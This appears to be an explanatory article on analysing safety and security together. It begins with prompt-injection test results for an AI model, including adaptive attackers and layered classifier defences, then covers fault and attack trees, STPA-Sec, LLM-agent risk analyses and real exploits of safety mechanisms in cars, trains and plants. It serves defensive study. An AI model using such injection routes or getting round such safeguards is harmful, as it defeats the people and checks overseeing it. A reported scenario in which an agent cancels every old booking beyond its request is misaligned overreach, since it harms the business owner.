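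Fable 5.1's results also depend on a safeguard meant for a different problem. When a classifier flags a request as possibly involving hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead of Fable 5.1. This made no visible difference on the benchmark of fixed attacks, where 0.06% of attacks succeeded through Opus 4.8 and 0.07% against Fable 5.1. The stronger adaptive attacker succeeded only through Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of requests, and never on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

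Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable. Gray Swan trains its attacker against earlier Claude models, which may favour attacks that work on Opus 4.8. The classifier also determines which requests go to each model, so the two sets of requests may differ in difficulty. Still, the fixed attacks produced no evidence that the fallback was a weak point.

Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because real attackers can rarely practise on the exact task they will attack or make 200 attempts unnoticed. Results also vary with the setting. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its graphical interface, the adaptive attacker succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts, though each success was in a different one of the 14 scenarios. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection test.

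In a separate browser test, Anthropic attacked Fable 5.1 ten times in each of 110 environments. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. None succeeded with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get past both, but an attacker who can adapt will look for attacks that both miss. The browser test reused attacks from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7, so it did not include such an attacker.

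## How industrial and automotive engineers analyse safety and security together

Industrial safety analysts routinely multiply the miss rates of two protective layers, as in the example of Anthropic's browser safeguards. Engineers of chemical plants, power grids and cars had to account for attackers who could defeat both layers at once well before developers of AI agents did. In response, they use co-analysis, which examines accidental hazards and deliberate attacks on the same system together.

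### Why the fields were separate

Safety engineers traditionally estimate how often a type of sensor or valve fails, and add protections until the estimated accident rate is acceptable. Security analysts have no such rate for attackers, so they judge how difficult an attack would be. They typically consider the time, knowledge and tools it would require, as Dantas and Nigam explain in *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2021).

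In *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018) argue that attacks and faults have probabilities of different orders of magnitude, so a numerical safety case built on fault rates stops making sense once it has to cover attacks. They knew of no technique for presenting a numerical case that covered both.

Working separately also caused practical problems. Security engineers might propose a mechanism that slowed a system more than its safety case allowed, and the conflict might emerge only late in development, when few alternatives remained. Security teams also missed useful information in safety analyses, which list the worst things a system can do and the failures that lead to them. That is much of what a security tester needs to know, but according to Nigam and colleagues, it was often stored in Word documents and other formats that software could not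 readily process.

### Four relations between safety and security

In 2010 Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou described four relationships between safety and security measures, which may reinforce each other, depend on each other, conflict, or be independent. *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) helped to establish this scheme.

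Alice's message to Bob is an example of reinforcement. The message authentication code that protects it against forgers also detects noise, so it needs no separate checksum, as Nigam and colleagues point out. The benefit here goes only from security to safety. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends defining one-way reinforcement first and treating mutual reinforcement as a special case.

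An airbag's safety depends on its security. Even with reliable sensors, an airbag is unsafe if an intruder can easily set it off while someone is driving.

Passwords on medical records show a conflict, since they keep patients' data private but can delay a doctor in an emergency.

A firewall on a communication channel that carries no safety information is independent of safety. On a channel that does carry safety information, the same firewall may block a message that would prevent an accident, so it conflicts with safety. Dantas and Nigam use this example to show that a measure's effect on safety depends on where engineers place it.

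### Combined attack and fault trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. Where causes meet at an AND gate, all of them must occur for the event above to happen, while at an OR gate one is enough. The lowest entries are basic failures, such as a jammed lock. Fault trees date from the early 1960s. In the 1990s security researchers adapted them into attack trees, which have an attacker's goal at the top and individual attack steps at the bottom.

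Engineers search a tree for its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. An event that can cause the top event by itself is a cut set of one and deserves attention first.

Engineers can combine the two kinds of tree in several ways. They can treat each basic failure in a fault tree as something an attacker might want to cause, and add an attack tree beneath it. They can also mix failures and attack steps freely in a single tree. One version of this mixed tree, called an attack-fault tree, can also record the order in which events must happen.

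Suppose a chemical tank has two electronic protections against excess pressure, and each fails one time in 1,000 when needed. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that technicians maintain both protections through the same network link, and that there is a 1% chance that an attacker has breached the link and disabled them both. The top event becomes

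(protection A fails AND protection B fails) OR attacker breaches the link

and its probability is

1 − (1 − 0.000001) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.010001

The risk is now about 1%, some 10,000 times higher than before, because the breach alone is one of the two minimal cut sets. The other contains two unlikely failures.

More reliable protections would barely help. If each failed one time in 10,000, the chance of both failing by accident would drop to one in 100 million, but the total chance of losing both, by accident or attack, would still be about 1%. A third protection on the same link would help just as little. Taking one protection off the link would help much more. The one still on the link would fail about 1.1% of the time, by accident or attack, and the other one time in 1,000, so the chance of losing both would be about one in 91,000, provided the attacker had no other way to reach the isolated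 protection.

An ordinary fault tree might already include the link as a common cause, because a faulty update could disable both protections by accident. But engineers would enter the rate of faulty updates, which may be tiny, so the calculated risk of losing both protections could look reassuringly low.

The 1% is the weakest number in the calculation because it is a judgement about an attacker, whereas the one in 1,000 can come from test data. Kolb and colleagues explain that fault trees and attack trees also often treat OR gates differently. If two independent faults each have a 10% probability, a fault tree gives a 19% chance of at least one. If two attack routes each have a 10% chance of success, an attack tree usually gives 10%, because it assumes the attacker picks the best route. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) therefore keeps safety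 and security metrics separate. Its method finds a range of attacks with different trade-offs between the metrics, rather than a single worst attack.

The choice of top event also affects which attacks a tree includes. A burglar may set off a fire alarm because the alarm unlocks a door. A tree whose top event is "people trapped in a fire" would miss this attack, since nobody is trapped and the burglar's aim is theft. Kolb and colleagues note that attackers often cause a safety fault only as a step towards something else.

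### Starting from unsafe control actions

A system can cause harm even when every part works as its designers intended. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation and for autonomous vehicles, therefore starts by examining how the system is controlled, rather than which parts might break. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, human or machine, that issue commands and receive feedback. They then look for cases where a controller could cause harm by failing to give a command, giving it in the wrong situation, giving it too early or too late, or stopping it too soon.

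STPA-Sec extends the method to security. *SAMD* (2026), a paper on medical devices that use AI, lists five steps. The example here, adapted from Kolb and colleagues, applies them to a door lock.

1. Identify the unacceptable losses, which are injury in a fire and theft.
2. Identify the hazards that could lead to them. Someone may be unable to get out, or a stranger may be able to get in.
3. List the control actions, in this case locking and unlocking.
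4. Work out when each action is unsafe. Locking is unsafe if it traps someone during a fire. It is also unsafe while the door is open, because the bolt then stops the door from closing and anyone can walk in.
5. Set constraints that prevent this. People inside must always be able to unlock the door, and the bolt must not move unless the door is shut.

A careless employee and an intruder could both lock an open door, and the same constraint covers both. The cause matters when engineers decide how to enforce the constraint. A warning sign may be enough for the employee, but only a mechanism that holds the bolt back will stop the intruder.

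According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), STPA-Sec treats security problems mainly as threats to safety and supports only safety-related security goals. An analyst who starts from possible physical injuries may therefore never consider a leak of confidential data. The analysis is also largely manual and relies on people who know the system well.

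### Adding attackers to a list of failures

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from parts to consequences. Engineers take each function and list the ways it can fail. It might stop altogether, give wrong results, act when it should not, or work only partly. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, and multiply the scores:

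priority = severity × occurrence × detection

A disastrous but very rare failure might score 9 × 1 × 4 = 36, and a moderate, fairly common one 5 × 5 × 4 = 100, so engineers would deal with the moderate failure first. That order may be wrong if an attacker can cause the disastrous failure at will. Nigam and colleagues warn that a security engineer can learn little about attacks from the occurrence score.

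Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA) adds security to this procedure by having analysts trace how a part's vulnerabilities, as well as its failures, could lead to harm. A related method, SAHARA, combines the car industry's hazard analysis with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

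Both methods suit companies that already carry out the safety analysis, because their engineers can extend documents they know. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) classes both as component-based and contrasts them with STPA-Sec, which emphasises interactions between parts more. An analyst who assesses the tank's two protections one at a time could rate each correctly and still overlook the link they share.

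### What the standards require

The car industry has separate but formally connected standards for safety and security. ISO 26262 covers safety and grades functions from A to D, with D for the most critical. Its 2018 edition requires companies to maintain communication between the people responsible for functional safety and cybersecurity. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cybersecurity and calls for the two groups to exchange information about hazards, threats, and security requirements that might conflict with safety requirements.

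ISO/SAE 21434 illustrates its procedure with a car's headlamps. In *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), Dantas, Nigam and Ruess work through this example using a draft of the standard, and rate the sudden loss of headlamps at night as "major" for safety and for the car's operation, and "negligible" for privacy and money. The standard requires engineers to derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, so that the safety and security teams judge the severity of the same accident in the same way. The safety team still estimates the accident's likelihood from fault rates, while the security team estimates it from the feasibility of an attack.

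Industrial plants also have separate standards for safety and security. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems. Under its 2010 edition, engineers should analyse security threats if their hazard analysis finds that malicious or unauthorised action is reasonably foreseeable. The IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial control systems. Under its system requirements, security measures must not impair essential functions, including safety functions. IEC TR 63069, a non-binding technical report from 2019, gives guidance on using the two standards together. It recommends that security measures protect safety functions, that safety measures not weaken security, and that engineers check that the two are compatible.

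These documents mostly require safety and security teams to share information and resolve conflicts. They largely let companies decide how to find those conflicts.

### Gaps in the methods

Conflicts between safety and security are hard to find with plain fault trees and attack trees, which cannot express them. These trees have only AND and OR gates, so an additional failure can never improve the outcome. But an unlocked door weakens security and helps people escape a fire. To count the same fact as both harmful and helpful, a model needs a NOT gate or something equivalent. Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 modelling methods that cover both safety and security. Half of them combined fault trees with attack trees, and only five of the 14 could express all four relations.

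None of the 14 had introduced a new element to represent how safety and security interact, or a new way to measure that interaction. The published examples were also small. One of the largest, a tree for an oil pipeline, had only 24 gates, whereas researchers have published many large case studies of safety alone and of security alone.

A second survey, *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems* (Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille, 2020), examined 95 papers from 1992 to 2018 and concluded that no method stood out. Only four of the papers covered the whole development process, and three focused on testing. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) cites a 2023 survey that still found no model that precisely represented the interactions between safety and security.

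Software can detect some conflicts between safety and security requirements if engineers state both precisely. Kolb and colleagues described the locked door in Alloy, a modelling language with software that searches for situations that break a rule. One rule was that everyone must be able to escape a fire, and another was that no burglar can enter. Any change that guaranteed escape either let the burglar in or required the building never to catch fire.

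Dantas and Nigam instead encoded common safety and security designs, along with rules about when a security design might cause a failure and when a safety design might give an attacker a target. Their program automatically applies these rules to a proposed system, and they demonstrated it on the headlamp example. In both approaches, the software can find only conflicts that follow from what engineers have written down.

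### Evidence that joint analysis finds more

*Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, October 2026) reports a dangerous failure that an analysis of attacks and faults alone had missed. The study used a simulated chemical plant that is a common test case in research. Its model included possible attacks on the plant's network, 32 faults in the chemical process and the procedures that operators follow after each fault. A planning program then searched for any sequence of events that an attacker could start and that would end in the reactor rupturing.

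When the model contained only attacks and faults, the program found that an attacker could disturb the reactor's pressure but not rupture it. When the researchers added the safety procedures, the program found a route to rupture. One procedure required a check that temporarily connected a normally offline workstation to the network, where an attacker could reach it. Podder and colleagues confirmed the sequence on a test bench. Isolating the workstation during the check closed the route.

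Separate teams could easily miss this route, because a safety engineer would see a sensible check and a security engineer would see an offline workstation. But the researchers compared their program with earlier models that end the analysis when a fault occurs, not with human teams working separately. They also had to know that the check connected the workstation and enter that fact in the model. The program then found how the known facts combined. So far, the evidence comes from one simulated plant.

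Two other comparisons are less direct, because neither tested a joint analysis against separate ones. Wei and Madnick analysed wireless software updates for cars with STPA-Sec and with CHASSIS, another joint method, which is based on diagrams of how people use and misuse a system. STPA-Sec identified more hazards, while CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart derived software safety requirements. STPA was more effective than fault trees or FMEA but took longer. The experiment did not cover security.

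### Applications to language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI agents. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA on an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, without any attacker involved, reveals the appointment to a colleague in the email about the change.

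Doshi and colleagues began with the people affected and what each would want to avoid. The user would not want private information to leak, and the user's colleagues would not want to miss a change. The researchers therefore required the agent to leave private information out of emails unless the user authorises it, and to promptly tell everyone attending about a change. They turned these requirements into rules that software outside the agent could enforce. One rule blocks private data from reaching people who should not see it, and the other requires an email to each attendee after every change.

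They then tested the design in Alloy. Without the rules, the software quickly found sequences in which private data leaked. With the rules, it found no leaks in any sequence up to a set length, and the agent could still move a meeting and notify people. The two requirements were therefore compatible. This was not guaranteed, because an agent could also protect privacy by sending no emails at all.

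The data-flow rule applies whether the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's hidden instructions. However, the test covered a simplified model of the agent, not a working product. The rule also relies on accurate labels, so if the calendar marks the medical appointment as public, the email can still reveal it.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) also applied STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. It found both accidental and adversarial problems, including model calls missing from the logs, reports sent out with unresolved errors, and tampered descriptions that could steer the results. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied STPA to the risk of losing control of an AI system and turned each hazard into a constraint specifying a state the system must not enter.

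Researchers have also adapted these trees to LLM-based systems. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applied attack trees with added defences to a healthcare system. In its trees, a defence makes an attack step harder but doesn't remove it. In *MATRA* (2026), Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues used trees with both malicious and accidental branches to study OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They imagined a developer who runs a small booking business and lets the agent answer customers' emails and use the company's database.

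Their method gives likelihood and impact a score from 1 to 3 and multiplies them, so the highest risk is 9.

| Possible harm | Cause | Added controls | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records leak | Malicious customer | Sandbox that blocks network access | 9 | 9 |
| Customer records leak | Malicious customer | Sandbox, approved email recipients only, filtered replies | 9 | 3 |
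| Database overloads | Competitor | Limits on database queries | 9 | 3 |
| Booking records become corrupted | Agent's own mistake | Read-only database access | 6 | 3 |

For records to leak, an attacker must both manipulate the agent and get the data out. The method scores the likelihood of each step by its easiest route, then takes the lower score as the overall likelihood. The sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands, blocked one route for getting data out. But the agent's messaging tools ran outside it, so an easy route remained and the risk stayed at 9. The risk fell only when the added controls covered the remaining routes, though those controls did not make the agent any harder to manipulate.

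In the accidental case, the agent receives an ordinary request to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but it drops the word "unpaid" and cancels every booking that old. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that analysts should examine an agent's accidents as rigorously as attacks, because an agent with such broad access can do serious damage without an attacker.

The scores are expert judgements on a coarse scale, so a drop from 6 to 3 does not mean corruption would happen half as often. The starting score for the accident may also be too high. Van hamme and colleagues rated the impact of accidental corruption as moderate, but they gave each scenario the highest impact found for any cause, including attacks. With the moderate rating, the risk would fall from 4 to 2.

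That choice does not affect the order of the results. Read-only access prevents the agent from changing bookings, so an attacker who had taken control of the agent would also be unable to change them through the same account. It would not stop the attacker from reading customers' records.

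## Safety mechanisms that attackers have used in cars, railways and process plants

Podder and colleagues ruptured a simulated reactor, but real cars, trains and plants also have safety mechanisms that an attacker can exploit, and in some cases people have done so.

An attacker can forge the trigger for a safety mechanism, making a train brake on a clear line, for example, or a healthy part shut itself down. An attacker can also disable the mechanism so that it doesn't respond to real danger. Missing authentication, where equipment obeys commands without checking who sent them, is a weakness rather than an attack, but it can make forgery easy.

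| Case | How the mechanism can fail under attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Error counters in cars | Forged trigger | Demonstrations on test networks and real vehicles |
| End-of-train brakes in North America | Missing authentication | Researchers' findings, with no known attack |
| Emergency radio-stop in Poland | Forged trigger, made possible by missing authentication | Real incidents |
| Safety controllers at a petrochemical plant | Disabled protection | Real attack, which failed |
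| Germanwings cockpit door | Disabled protection, by an insider | Real crash, with 150 deaths |

The cockpit door is the reverse of the other cases, because it was a security measure that defeated safety.

### Error counters in cars

A modern car contains many computers, called electronic control units, which run the engine, brakes and other equipment. Most cars connect them with a Controller Area Network (CAN), a design from the 1980s in which the units share one line and every unit receives every message. A unit that detects an error in a message signals the others to discard it, and the sender transmits it again.

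This works well against an occasional burst of noise. But a defective unit might produce errors constantly and keep the others from communicating. CAN's designers therefore made each unit count its own errors and withdraw from the network if there are too many. *Error Handling of In-vehicle Networks Makes Them Vulnerable* (Cho and Shin, 2016) describes the rules. A unit keeps one count for sending and one for receiving. A failed transmission adds 8 to the sending count, and a successful one subtracts 1. An error in a message it receives adds 1 to the receiving count, and an error-free message subtracts 1.

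| Counts | State | What the unit does |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 127 or below | Error-active | Sends normally and interrupts messages in which it detects errors |
| Either above 127 | Error-passive | Still sends, but its error signals no longer interrupt other units |
| Sending count above 255 | Bus-off | Disconnects from the network |

The uneven scoring lets a unit recover from a brief disturbance but removes one that fails persistently. If a share *e* of a unit's transmissions fail, its sending count changes on average by

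8*e* − (1 − *e*) = 9*e* − 1

per transmission. In the long run the count therefore rises if more than one transmission in nine fails. A broken unit that starts from zero and never sends successfully passes 127 at its 16th failure, when the count reaches 128, and 255 at its 32nd, when it reaches 256.

Losing a unit is serious, so most cars then enter a "limp home" mode, with preset values, limited engine speed and warning lights. The driver can usually reach a garage, but the car may later stop working altogether if the missing unit is important enough.

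The error handling treats a unit whose transmissions keep failing as defective. Cho and Shin showed that an attacker who controls one unit can exploit this by making a healthy unit's transmissions fail until the healthy unit disconnects itself. The healthy unit follows its error-handling rules correctly, but the attacker causes the failures it responds to. Cho and Shin demonstrated the attack on a laboratory network and on two real vehicles.

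The attacker first needs control of a unit on the network. Cho and Shin assumed the attacker had this control because others had already shown how to get it. In 2015, for example, researchers remotely disabled a Jeep Cherokee on a highway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Attackers in earlier cases of that kind had to painstakingly work out what a particular model's messages meant. Attacking the error handling avoids that work because all CAN networks handle errors the same way.

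Message authentication codes do not solve the problem either. They let the receiver reject forged messages, but here the harm is that genuine messages never arrive. Cho and Shin also point out that the symptoms resemble ordinary network errors, so intrusion detection software may report a fault instead of an attack.

In *Exposing New Vulnerabilities of Error Handling Mechanism in CAN*, Serag, Bhatia and colleagues (2021) describe three more vulnerabilities in the same rules. They found these with a tool that puts a unit under many different error conditions and flags unexpected behaviour. By combining the vulnerabilities, an attacker with no prior knowledge of the vehicle could find a safety-critical unit, silence it and prevent it from recovering. The researchers confirmed this on a test network and one real vehicle.

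The industry group CAN in Automation has disputed that the error handling is at fault. Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano had attached extra electronics to a CAN network and forced units to disconnect, and press reports described a vulnerability in CAN itself. In the group's reply, *CAN fault confinement*, Holger Zeltwanger called the behaviour "a feature not a flaw". He accepted that the attack worked, but noted that it required physical access to the car. Someone with that access could also cut the wires or flatten the tyres. The error handling exists to keep one unit from "unintendedly" blocking the whole network, and it does that well. Zeltwanger concluded that carmakers should secure every external connection to the network, including the diagnostic port that garages use.

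Zeltwanger's comparison with cut wires is a good answer to the Milan study but a weaker one to Cho and Shin, whose attacker adds no hardware and may have got in remotely. He anticipated this objection, pointing out that a remote attacker could block the network anyway by flooding it with high-priority messages. But flooding is easy to notice and affects every unit, whereas an attack on the error counters can target one unit and look like a breakdown. An attacker may also want to impersonate the silenced unit, which cutting a wire would not allow.

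Both sides agree on how the mechanism behaves, but they disagree on whether the people who design a fault-handling rule are responsible for what happens once an attacker is on the network. In the 1980s, cars had no wireless connections, so it was reasonable for designers to rely on door locks to keep attackers off the network.

*MichiCAN*, published in 2025 by Pesé, Gozubuyuk and colleagues, describes a defence that uses the same rules against the attacker. Each protected unit stores a list of the message identifiers that legitimate units use. It treats a message from another unit as an attack if the message carries the protected unit's own identifier, or if it has high priority and an identifier that is not on the list. The protected unit then makes the sender's transmissions fail until the sender disconnects. The researchers tested this on a prototype network and a real vehicle.

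An earlier defence, Parrot, also forced attackers off the network, but by sending so many messages that the network could reach 100% of its capacity. The recommended maximum is 80%, because safety-critical messages may arrive late above that level. MichiCAN avoids the extra traffic by reading and writing individual bits, which many newer units can do without additional hardware.

That low-level access would also be useful to an attacker, so Pesé and colleagues recommend isolating it from the parts of a unit that outsiders might reach, such as the entertainment system. They also assume that the attacker's unit obeys the CAN protocol, including the rule that makes it disconnect. The defence still has to infer which unit is at fault. If a garage fitted a legitimate new part and nobody updated the lists, the other units could treat it as an intruder.

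### End-of-train brakes in North America

Freight trains used to end with a caboose, a wagon from which the crew watched the rest of the train. In the 1980s, North American railways began replacing it with a device on the last wagon that communicates with the locomotive by radio. The device reports the air pressure in the brake pipe and whether the rear of the train is moving (Stephens, 2025, *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability*).

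The locomotive can also command the device to apply the brakes from the rear. An air pipe runs the length of the train, and the driver applies the brakes by lowering the pressure in it at the front. If something blocks the pipe, the wagons behind the blockage may not brake, and on a steep descent the train can run away. The radio command lowers the pressure at the rear, so those wagons brake as well.

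The link has to work over long distances and through interference, so each message includes a BCH checksum. Schneier (2025) notes in *Hacking Trains* that the checksum detects errors and interference, but that the link has no encryption or authentication. The receiver therefore treats any correctly formed message as coming from the train's own equipment.

The checksum in Alice's message to Bob had the same weakness, because a forger could simply recompute it. To compare a checksum with an authentication code, suppose that each message carries a 16-bit check value. If noise turns a message into random bits, the chance that the check value still happens to match is

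1 / 2¹⁶ = 1 / 65,536

This holds for a checksum and for an authentication code of the same length. But a checksum gives no protection against deliberate forgery, whereas an attacker without the secret key has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing the authentication code on each try. Real systems generally use longer codes because an attacker may be able to guess many times.

A checksum can be better than an authentication code at catching accidental errors. A BCH code can be designed to catch every error that affects up to a set number of bits, and can repair some of them, whereas an authentication code only makes an undetected error very unlikely. A noisy radio link may need both. A brake command also needs protection against someone who records a genuine message and resends it, so a secure protocol includes a number that the receiver accepts only once.

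Authentication could cause a rear device to reject a genuine emergency command if the device and the locomotive held different keys, perhaps because a crew had fitted a device from another railway. Engineers who add authentication to a brake therefore have to make key handling as dependable as the brake itself.

There is no known attack on these devices, but people have warned about them repeatedly. According to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the Association of American Railroads, which maintains the protocol, first received a report of the weakness in 2005. The researcher Neil Smith found it independently in 2012 and spent several years trying to get it fixed, with help from a US government team. By Smith's account, the association wanted not only laboratory proof but also proof from real trains, which would have been dangerous to obtain. A second researcher, Eric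 Reuter, presented the problem at a security conference in 2018, and Smith submitted his findings again in 2024.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) that an attacker could send brake commands to the device at the rear of a train. This could stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. CISA published the advisory in July 2025 and revised it in September. The agency rates the severity of the weakness at 8.1 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 7.2 on a newer one.

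People who accept that the weakness exists still disagree about how much damage it could do. Smith said publicly that an attacker could use inexpensive equipment from very far away to derail trains or shut down the entire national railway. CISA's Chris Butera replied that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment, so widespread disruption would be hard without many people spread across the country. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says an attacker would need to be within radio range. That supports Butera's point about a nationwide attack, but it is little reassurance about an attack on one train.

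CISA also classes the attack's complexity as "low". This does not necessarily contradict Butera, because complexity on the scale CISA uses refers mainly to obstacles outside the attacker's control, not to the skill required.

No software update will fix the existing devices. The flaw is in the shared standard, so if only one manufacturer added authentication, its products could not communicate with everyone else's. Siemens says no software fix is planned and the long-term solution is new equipment. CISA's interim advice includes firewalls and keeping control systems off the internet, but these do little to protect a radio link that an attacker can reach directly.

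The supplier Ondas (2025) announced in April that the Association of American Railroads had chosen a new radio standard, IEEE 802.16t. Ondas estimated that about 25,000 locomotives and 45,000 rear devices would need upgrading, and expected the work to begin in 2026. The announcement is mostly about reliability, since longer trains suffer more interference and lose contact more often, but Ondas also promises better security.

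Smith expected a slower start, with the new systems not ready until 2027 (SC Media), and estimated that replacement could take five to seven years and cost $7 billion to $10 billion (CyberInsider). That is at least $100,000 for each of the 70,000 devices, so the estimate must either include much more than the hardware or be too high. In its September 2025 revision, CISA still described the association as "pursuing" new equipment and protocols. If Smith's timetable is right, the old devices will remain in use into the 2030s, more than 25 years after the first report.

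### Poland's emergency radio-stop

Polish trains have an emergency function called radio-stop. A signaller or driver who notices a danger, such as two trains approaching each other on the same track, may not have time to contact each driver. Radio-stop lets them send one radio signal that makes every suitably equipped train in range brake.

The system relies on only railway staff sending the signal, and only when they believe there is danger. It also allows needless stops because they are much less harmful than collisions. This design is sensible for preventing accidents, since someone who has seen a blocked track should not have to enter a password before sending the signal.

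In August 2023, people without authority broadcast the radio-stop signal in Poland and disrupted about 20 trains. *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (Schneier, 2023) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who explained that radio-stop commands had neither encryption nor authentication. The necessary equipment was cheap, and people had discussed the signal openly on railway forums for years. Schneier was sceptical of calling the incident a cyberattack. The senders did not have to break into a computer, and the trains' equipment worked as designed.

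The radio-stop signal had also been misused before. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes an investigation by Poland's Supreme Audit Office that covered disturbances from unauthorised radio-stop signals between 2020 and 2023. The auditors found that the infrastructure minister's crisis plan identified no risks to the railways, although it covered similar risks on the roads.

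The same audit describes an accidental failure that disrupted far more trains than the forged signals of August 2023. In March 2022, a breakdown of electronic traffic control led railways to cancel 457 trains and delayed another 1,328, many of them by more than two hours. The forged signals had a limited range, and each affected train went into a safe state, so the direct result was delay rather than a crash.

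Stopping all the trains on a railway prevents collisions, but it may not serve the country's safety. Poland was a main route for supplies to Ukraine, and an attacker could obstruct them by stopping trains, without damaging any. Repeated false alarms could also make drivers slower to trust a real one.

The planned remedy was GSM-R, a digital railway radio system that encrypts communications and checks each radio's identity. This makes it much harder for an outsider to forge a command, but a member of staff or someone with a stolen radio could still send a false alarm. The railway should not make staff prove that a danger is real before the trains stop. It can instead record which radio sent each alarm and investigate afterwards, which the old system made difficult.

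### Triton and the safety controllers

At a petrochemical plant, ordinary control equipment keeps temperatures and pressures within their normal range. A separate safety system shuts the process down if it becomes dangerous. Many plants use Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers for this purpose. Each controller contains three processors that run the same program and vote on what to do, so one processor can fail without causing an explosion or an unnecessary shutdown.

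This design assumes that processors fail independently and that anyone who loads a new program is an authorised engineer. All three processors receive their program by the same route, so a malicious program can reach all of them, and their outputs will then match.

In 2017, attackers got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware, now known as Triton, on its controllers after reaching the workstation that engineers used to program them. The security company FireEye, which investigated, pointed out that the attackers could have shut down the plant without touching the safety system, so their interest in it suggested that they wanted to be able to cause physical damage. The US Department of Justice later alleged that they designed the malware to make the safety system appear normal while it no longer protected the plant.

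The attackers did not succeed. The plant shut down in June and again in August, and nobody was hurt. FireEye found that the redundant processors had failed a check comparing their programs, and that the controllers had then stopped the process. It judged, with moderate confidence, that the attackers had caused the shutdown by mistake.

A check meant for accidental faults therefore exposed a deliberate attack, which is a benefit of redundancy. But the plant was also lucky, because the check caught an error in the attackers' work, and a more careful attack might have passed it.

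Staff also took longer to discover the attack because they expected an accident. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, later said that staff looked for an ordinary fault after the June shutdown and then restarted the plant. They found the malware only after the second shutdown, two months later, and the attackers still had access in the meantime.

Engineers have to turn a physical key switch on each controller to "program" before they can load new software. At this plant, staff had left the switch in that position. Schneider Electric advised using the position only during scheduled changes, keeping the safety system on an isolated network and locking the controllers' cabinets. The switch is a strong safeguard because nobody can turn it remotely, but it has to be in the right position before an intrusion. US government analysts found that Triton, once installed, could give attackers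 continued access to a controller's memory whatever the key's position.

In 2022 the Department of Justice made public its charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. The case has not come to trial.

Triton is the clearest example of an attacker targeting the safety system itself. Victims at least notice that something has happened when an attacker forges a trigger, but a disabled safety system may show no symptoms until the plant needs it. Operators would keep relying on it, and might reasonably run the process closer to its limits than they would without a safety system.

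### The Germanwings cockpit door

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, aviation regulators required airliners to have cockpit doors reinforced against forced entry. As a safety measure in case the pilots fall unconscious, a crew member outside can enter an emergency code on a keypad, and the door will open unless somebody in the cockpit refuses entry. Because hijackers might force a crew member to reveal the code, a pilot inside can flip a switch that keeps the door locked and disables the keypad for a time.

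The arrangement works only if a pilot who is conscious and refuses entry has a good reason. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot kept the door locked and deliberately flew the aircraft into the French Alps. The captain tried to break in but could not. All 150 people on board died.

France's accident investigators, the BEA, listed the strength of the door among the reasons nobody could intervene. A crash less than 18 months earlier had shown the same danger. In November 2013, the captain of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight locked out the co-pilot and crashed the aircraft in Namibia, killing all 33 people on board.

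Authentication would have made no difference in either case, because both pilots were entitled to be in the cockpit. This is what Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou call a conflict between safety and security, and a better lock does not resolve it. A code that the person inside could not block would have let the captain in, but it would also have let in any hijacker who obtained it.

The BEA therefore did not recommend changing the door. It concentrated on pilots' health, because several doctors had treated the co-pilot for mental illness and none had told the aviation authorities. It called for clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and for support that would make pilots less afraid of losing their income if they reported an illness.

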